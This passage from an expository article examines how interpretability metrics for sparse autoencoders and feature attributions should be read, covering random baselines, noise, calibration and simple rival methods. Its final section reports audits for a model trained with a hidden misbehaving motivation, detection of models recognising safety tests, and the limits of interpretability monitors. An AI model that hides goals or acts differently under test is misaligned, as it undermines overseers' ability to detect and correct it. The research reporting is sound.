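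- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder vector can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting value must stay at or above 0.8.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder vectors stay at random values, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on auto-interpretability, sparse probing with a single latent, and causal editing. A causal edit might, for example, replace some latents' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone.

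In the headline results, the restricted SAEs score close to the fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on auto-interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the restricted scores don't all come from the same SAE. The probing score comes from the SAE with a frozen decoder, which scores 0.55 on editing. The editing score comes from the soft-frozen one, which scores 0.66 on probing.

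The frozen decoder also does much worse at reconstruction. With JumpReLU, a common SAE design, its explained variance was 0.58, against 0.85 for the fully trained version. It does worse on causal editing too. With BatchTopK, another design, it scored 0.57 to 0.62 over a range of sparsity levels where the trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74. For the reconstruction and probing results above, Korznikov and colleagues drew the frozen directions to match the overall pattern of variation in the model's activations, so they weren't fully random. With directions drawn uniformly, BatchTopK's explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

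### How much a soft-frozen direction can learn

A vector that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still turn by about 37 degrees. It can become 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction, so a latent that starts out perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

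Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, with a soft-frozen decoder, the chance that any latent can align exactly with a given feature is below 10⁻³⁰⁰. Many latents could still align strongly with features, and the decoder is not a random dictionary.

Tighter limits show how much the remaining freedom matters. The table gives results for BatchTopK, with the second column calculated from the limit.

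| Minimum similarity with starting direction | Highest similarity with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Fully frozen, uniform directions | 0.00 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

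Causal editing loses little until the decoder is completely frozen, when its score falls by 0.12. Small changes in direction evidently account for much of the performance. This supports Korznikov and colleagues' suspicion that SAEs can score well while staying close to where they started. In one ordinary SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most decoder vectors had barely turned.

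The editing scores should also be compared with 0.5, the score of an edit that changes nothing, since it averages 0 for the intended fact and 1 for the others. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B collapsed during training and explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485. The frozen decoder scored 0.55, so its margin over 0.5 is only about a quarter of the trained SAE's. At a later layer of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51, so very little can be concluded from the frozen versions' similar scores there.

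### Which part of a latent the metric tests

Freezing the decoder leaves the encoder free to learn when each latent should be active, so a frozen decoder is a weak test of whether the descriptions reflect anything learned. Chanin demonstrated this by damaging an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One version shuffled the decoder vectors among the latents, and another had a random encoder and decoder but the same average number of active latents as the original.

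| SAE | Probing with five latents | Auto-interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Fully random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder directions gave almost every latent the wrong direction but made no difference to probing or auto-interpretability scores, because neither metric uses the decoder. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know when a latent is active, but changing the model's behavior by adding the latent's direction requires evidence about the decoder, which a high auto-interpretability score doesn't provide.

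The fully random SAE did clearly worse on all three. Its auto-interpretability score was 0.694, about what a judge would get by calling every snippet inactive. The test in *SAEBench* uses ten random snippets and four that activate the latent, so that judge would usually get ten of the 14 right, or 0.71. A useless description would therefore score close to a fixed threshold of 0.7.

The frozen encoder is a better comparison for descriptions than either version of the frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues found that about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on a test where the latent was active on half the snippets, so chance was 0.5. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Random encoder vectors can produce some latents that are easy to describe, but far fewer than training does.

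### Tests with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also built synthetic activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and the same average sparsity as the data, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.8.

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The two designs are similar, but TopK keeps a fixed number of latents active for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's stricter rule leaves less room for wrong solutions. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other three designs found mainly the most common features.

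These results rule out a fixed standard such as "0.67 explained variance means the features are right", but they don't rule out using explained variance to rank SAEs. On a second synthetic benchmark with correlated features, Korznikov and colleagues report eight SAEs, covering four designs at two sparsity levels. Explained variance ranged from 0.773 to 0.947, and a measure of how closely latents matched the true features ranged from 0.309 to 0.825. The two measures ordered 27 of the 28 pairs of SAEs the same way. The ranking was therefore informative, but a raw value could still be misleading about quality. The SAE with 0.891 explained variance had an average match of only 0.489.

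TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to a real language model, where its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained version. Real activations may differ from the synthetic ones in important ways.

Chanin used known features to test the metrics themselves, with 35 trained SAEs and a perfect one whose directions and activations were exactly right. Single-latent probing for individual features had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how well the SAEs matched the true directions. Two other metrics from *SAEBench* did badly:

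- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) deletes latents associated with, for example, gender, and checks whether a biased classifier for professions improves. At its usual setting, it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When it deleted 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get lower scores.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes latents for one class, such as dentists, and checks that only the probe for that class gets worse. At its usual setting, it was unrelated to how well an SAE's directions matched the true ones.

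SCR and TPP scores also got worse as SAEs trained for longer on a real model, at least when many latents were deleted. Neither metric is therefore strong evidence in *SAEBench*'s comparison of trained and random networks, where SCR favored the trained network and TPP favored the random one. The advantage in sparse probing deserves more weight.

Auto-interpretability could not be part of this test, because synthetic features have no meaning in words for a language model to describe.

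### Whether the gaps exceed the noise

Chanin scored one SAE five times with different random seeds to see how much the results vary when the SAE stays the same. If s is the standard deviation of those scores, two SAEs that have each been scored once need to differ by at least

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The constant 2.78 allows for the fact that five runs give only a rough estimate of s. For auto-interpretability with 1,000 latents, s was 0.004 and the smallest reliable gap was 0.016. Korznikov and colleagues used 200 latents, which would raise it to about 0.036 if the noise comes mainly from which latents are sampled.

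Rescoring an SAE can change its score, and so can retraining it. The table compares the main gaps for BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B with the noise from each.

| Comparison with the fully trained SAE | Gap in its favor | Smallest reliable gap from rescoring | Standard deviations over three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-interpretability, headline pair | 0.03 | about 0.036 | one run only |
| Probing, frozen decoder | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.026 and 0.014 |
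| Causal editing, soft-frozen decoder | −0.008 | 0.004 | 0.049 and 0.038 |
| Causal editing, frozen decoder | 0.166 | 0.004 | 0.049 and 0.028 |

None of the three main gaps clearly exceeds the noise. The editing gap is larger than the limit from rescoring but much smaller than the variation between seeds. The fully frozen decoder's deficit on causal editing is far too large to be noise, as are the differences in explained variance, which hardly changed between seeds.

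A gap within the noise isn't evidence that two SAEs are equally good, especially with three runs of each. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 significance tests per metric across all their models, layers and restricted versions. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 tests for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for causal editing. So it usually beat the restricted versions, though often by a small margin. The researchers recommend reporting the gap for each metric instead of a single pass or fail.

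The same caution applies to random networks, because Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE, a tenth of the number in Chanin's test. The noise in any one comparison could be about three times as large, so a difference of a few hundredths between a trained and a random network might not show up at a single layer. The stronger evidence for their finding is that trained and random networks scored similarly across many layers and several model sizes.

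Differences between ordinary SAEs are even harder to detect. Chanin trained four variants of one design, Matryoshka, which learns nested dictionaries of several sizes, three times each. Only 7 of 34 metrics varied between the variants by clearly more than chance, and auto-interpretability was not one of them. On single-latent probing, a different variant scored best in each of the three repetitions.

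## Which score to use when deciding whether to rely on an explanation

Someone choosing between explanation methods only needs to know which one is better, and someone comparing models needs scores on a common scale. Accepting an individual explanation, or approving a method for decisions that can harm people, requires knowing how often explanations with a given score are wrong. None of the three readings shows this until someone has tested the metric on cases with known answers.

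### Choosing a method and comparing models

A researcher choosing between several attribution methods for one model can compare their raw scores if every method explains the same inputs under the same test settings. A pass mark doesn't help with this choice, and scaling the scores only changes how much each input counts towards the average. The comparison should still include random explanations, because even the best of the methods can be worse than chance, as in the retraining tests of Hooker and colleagues.

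The lead also has to be larger than the noise. Suppose method A beats method B by an average of 0.02 over 400 texts, and the difference on individual texts has a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error is 0.3/√400, or 0.015, so the lead could easily be luck.

Comparing models requires Normalized AOPC, reported with the average random score, because raw scores also reflect how many inputs a model relies on. Relying on few inputs may be desirable, but Edin and colleagues argue that researchers should measure it separately from faithfulness, using entropy.

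### What a pass shows about one explanation

Edin and colleagues imagine a physician who is confident that a patient has influenza, while a diagnostic model predicts meningitis. The physician might reconsider after seeing an attribution in which fever and a stiff neck are the important input features. Before acting on it, the physician would want to know how likely it is that these symptoms drove the prediction.

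Suppose a test passes 90% of faithful explanations and 5% of unfaithful ones, where "faithful" means accurate enough for this use. The first two rows of the table show the results for 2,000 explanations. In the last two rows, the test passes 40% of the unfaithful ones instead.

| Share faithful beforehand | Pass rate of unfaithful ones | Faithful explanations that pass | Unfaithful explanations that pass | Share of passes that are faithful |
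|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 540 | 70 | 89% |
| 5% | 5% | 90 | 95 | 49% |
| 30% | 40% | 540 | 560 | 49% |
| 5% | 40% | 90 | 760 | 11% |

The first two rows use the same test, but a pass means much less in the second, because so few of the explanations were faithful to begin with. The general rule is

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of faithful explanations / pass rate of unfaithful ones)

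The ratio in brackets is 90/5, or 18, in the first two rows and only 2.25 in the last two.

A top-5% threshold lets through 5% of random orders, and a p-value threshold of 0.05 limits how often null models pass. Neither 5% figure limits how often unfaithful explanations pass, because in practice those come from real methods, which usually get something right. Most of the neuron descriptions that Huang and colleagues audited would probably have passed a test against random pairings, despite their many errors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes ruling out results that also appear in random networks as "a low bar".

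A significance level doesn't give the 90% pass rate for faithful explanations either. If a strict threshold rejects half of them, the ratio of their pass rate to that of unfaithful explanations falls from 18 to 10.

### When relying on an explanation pays

Whether 89% is high enough depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let W be the cost of relying on a wrong explanation, R the cost of rejecting a right one, and p the probability that the explanation is right. Relying on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × R. Relying is cheaper when

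p > W / (W + R)

If relying on a wrong explanation is as harmful as rejecting a right one, an explanation has to be more than 50% likely to be right before it is worth relying on. If relying on a wrong one is four times as harmful, the threshold is 80%, and if it is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90%. An explanation that is 89% likely to be right therefore meets the first two thresholds but not the third, and one that is 49% likely to be right meets none of them.

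People can disagree about the threshold because a wrong explanation harms some of them more than others. A refusal letter that names the wrong factors may do the lender little harm, while the applicant spends a year fixing something that didn't affect the decision.

Investigating further is often a third option. If R is 1 and W is 9 for the explanation that is 89% likely to be right, relying on it has an expected loss of about 1.03 and rejecting it about 0.89. A check that settled the question would then be worth doing if the effort it took, measured in the same units, were less than 0.89.

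A second imperfect test can also help if it makes different mistakes from the first. If an explanation has a 49% chance of being correct and passes another test with the same pass rates, its chance rises to about 94%, as long as the two tests' errors are independent. Running the comprehensiveness test twice with similar replacement values would not meet this condition, because a wrong explanation that passed once would probably pass again.

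### From a score to a probability

None of the three readings gives p. Among the small models, the flawed explanation of the second linear model has the same scaled score (0.73) as the AND model's natural attribution, which is correct, and a higher percentile (67th versus 50th). The flawed and correct explanations of the first linear model also have the same raw score.

Someone has to calibrate the score on cases with known answers to get the probability that an explanation is faithful. Suppose a researcher collects 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful explanations and finds that 60 of the faithful ones and 6 of the unfaithful ones have a scaled score above 0.8. In this collection, 91% of the explanations above 0.8 are faithful. But if only 10% of explanations are faithful where people will use the metric, the starting odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 60/6 gives odds of 10 to 9, or a probability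 of about 53%.

That figure is also uncertain. Six passes out of 100 are compatible with a true pass rate from about 2% to 13%, which puts the probability between roughly 35% and 75%. A small calibration set therefore doesn't help much when the threshold is 90%.

The calibration cases should resemble the ones people will face. Synthetic data makes it easy to know the right answer, but TopK recovered known synthetic features almost perfectly and still had no advantage on a real language model. The unfaithful cases should be mistakes that real methods make, because if they are all random orderings, the calibration will only reproduce the significance level.

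Percentiles and scaled scores are still useful as inputs to the calibration and for rejecting some explanations early. An explanation isn't worth calibrating if it does no better than most random orders, or if the floor and ceiling for that model and input are almost equal. Accepting an individual explanation therefore requires a relative score, a minimum size for the difference, and a calibrated probability to weigh against the consequences of error.

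Sometimes a direct test makes a score unnecessary. For example, if a refusal letter is supposed to list changes that would be enough for approval, the lender can enter those changes and run the model once to see whether it approves the application.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

Applicants and physicians often use attributions to predict how a model would respond to a change. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some of the most popular methods can't guarantee better predictions than guessing.

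They treat the prediction as a choice between two possible behaviors, for example that the output rises as an input feature increases, or that it falls. Whatever rule the user applies to the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly switching to the second, each measured on the model for which the rule works worst. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on both, which already reaches the limit. The theorem holds under these conditions:

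- The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a set of reference inputs.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the model just adds up a separate function of each input feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behavior near the input with simple piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. Moderately large neural networks qualify.
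- The input feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the reference values lie outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The user sees only the attribution, and the guarantee has to cover every model in the class.

SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

The proof changes how the model behaves away from the input but keeps its behavior near the input the same. Suppose a model f has a single input feature with a value of 1, and the reference value is 0. Completeness then fixes the attribution at f(1) − f(0). One such model is f(x) = x. Another rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls in a straight line through 1 at x = 1. Both get an attribution of 1, but increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

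An attribution of zero is no safer, because f(1) and f(0) can be equal even if the output changes steeply in between. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values (SHAP attributions) that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patient survival. That conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the attributions.

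A worst-case result would matter less if the models that produce it were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. They took a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. Under a mild condition on the reference inputs, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagreed with the slope at x = 1 for between a quarter and a half of the models.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each method to predict whether slightly increasing or slightly decreasing an input feature would raise the output more, and whether a small change to the feature would affect the output much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

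The attributions can still be correct despite these results. In the one-feature example, an attribution of 1 correctly describes the effect of moving the feature from 0 to 1. A metric that removes the feature by setting it to 0 would give that attribution a good score, even though the applicant had asked about a small increase. Changing the floor, ceiling or random comparison would not reveal this mismatch, so how the score is read matters only when the metric tests the question being asked.

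Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a feature matters, one can try n random changes to it and see whether the output ever moves by more than ε. This never raises a false alarm for a feature that has no effect, and the chance of detecting one that does is

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the largest change of interest and L limits how fast the output can change. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five runs of the model detect an effect 92% of the time. But the number of runs grows exponentially when several features change together. For ten features, the same accuracy takes roughly 20,000 runs, which is practical for a small credit model but not for thousands of photographs.

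### Approving a method for high-stakes use

A hospital that approves a method in advance is approving it for every explanation it will produce. The hospital therefore needs a fixed standard, which means setting a maximum error rate and defining what counts as an error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a way to write that definition. It treats an explanation as a simplified model used to answer certain questions about the original model, so defining an error means specifying the questions, how much weight each gets, and how to measure a wrong answer.

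The cost formula can supply the maximum error rate. If relying on a wrong explanation is 99 times as bad as rejecting a right one, at most 1% of accepted explanations should be wrong. To be 95% confident of that, the hospital would need to check about 300 accepted explanations against known answers and find no errors, because a 1% error rate would produce no errors in 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If it found one error, it would need 473 explanations in total. Both figures assume that future patients resemble those in the test.

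Meeting the standard isn't enough if something simpler works better. Beating random explanations doesn't justify using a complicated method, because nobody would use a random explanation instead. Approval should also depend on how the method compares with the best simple alternative for the same job. Researchers have made this comparison for SAEs, and the results are much less favorable than those of comparisons with chance.

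### Sparse autoencoders against simple rivals

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAEs help people train probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page, and used activations from Gemma-2-9B. An SAE probe selects the latents whose activations differ most between the two classes and fits a simple classifier to them. They compared these probes with five ordinary kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, trained on the raw activations.

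For each task, the researchers chose the probe that did best on validation data, then repeated the choice with SAE probes among the candidates. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance on the test data fell slightly. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes showed no advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression.

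The SAE probes' win rate depended heavily on the strength of the ordinary probes they were compared with. SAE probes that used only the last token of each text beat the ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. On 60 of the tasks, the researchers also let SAE probes use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, and the win rate rose to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Once they could combine information from the whole text too, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

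Some individual latents still scored far above chance. One that responded to "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the same text translated into French. Another identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A high score for a latent therefore doesn't show that its description is right.

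SAEs did have some successes. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent often disagreed with the labels, and many of those sentences were mislabeled. On examples where a majority of three language models contradicted the original label, this latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. But logistic regression had also revealed errors in the dataset.

Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that probing is a proxy, and that even a model's true features might give a probe only a slight advantage. Their results are a good reason not to build classifiers with SAEs, but weaker evidence about whether latents correspond to anything real.

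*AxBench* (2025) makes a similar comparison for steering, which means changing a model's internal activations to make its output include a chosen concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than steering with a sparse autoencoder. A language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept, and the score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

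Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* that the descriptions were partly responsible for the poor results. They matched latents to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, kept only the best matches, and tuned the strength of the intervention for each one. On labels from several of the site's forums, SAE steering then performed about as well as LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small number of added weights. When they instead used 100 random latents with their existing descriptions, steering performed about as poorly as *AxBench* had found.

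This is good evidence that some latents steer well and that better labels help find them. It doesn't show that someone who starts with a concept can expect to find a suitable latent, because the method chose the concepts that matched latents best. Prompting also improved with the new labels and stayed ahead overall. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that prompting is hard to match, since developers train models to follow prompts, and they see steering mainly as a research tool. If activating a latent makes the model write about baseball, that is evidence for the description "baseball" that a prompt can't provide.

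The right comparison depends on how the explanation will be used. Someone who wants text about baseball should compare steering with prompting. Someone who wants to understand a model should compare latents with other internal units, and the easiest of these to obtain are the model's own neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons without training an SAE first, even in very large models. If that is right, a latent's description should have to score higher than a neuron's on the same test.

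### What laboratories say about relying on their tools

Anthropic's newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), shows that a method can far outperform its rivals and still be unreliable. One language model describes an activation in words, and another rebuilds the activation from the description. The score is the similarity between the rebuilt activation and the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that this training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, although the explanations do become more informative during training.

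Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which an auditor had to find the hidden motivation of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Auditors with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data that had instilled the motivation, while auditors with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. That is at least a fourfold improvement, and a good reason to give an auditor the tool. But auditors with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time, so their failure to find a hidden motivation would be very weak evidence that there was none.

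Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that its models recognize safety tests. Such signs appeared on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. The low rate in real conversations suggests that false alarms are rare on ordinary text, but it can't show how common they are on benchmark problems, which look quite different.

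Anthropic warns that NLA explanations "can be wrong". Some mention phrases that were never in the text. Those errors are easy to check, but errors about a model's internal reasoning would be harder to catch. The company's researchers therefore look for recurring themes instead of relying on single claims, and try to confirm findings with independent methods before fully trusting them.

Anthropic's interpretability team repeated this caution in December 2026 in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Tools that translate activations into text now underlie some of the monitors Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The team has also moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards work that can help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team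 had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, where it planned to work on problems directly and measure progress by experiment.

Using a tool as a monitor while refusing to depend on it is consistent with the cost formula. Suppose missing a serious problem is 99 times as bad as investigating needlessly. An alarm is then worth investigating if it is more than 1% likely to be right, but an all-clear justifies skipping the investigation only if it is more than 99% likely to be right.
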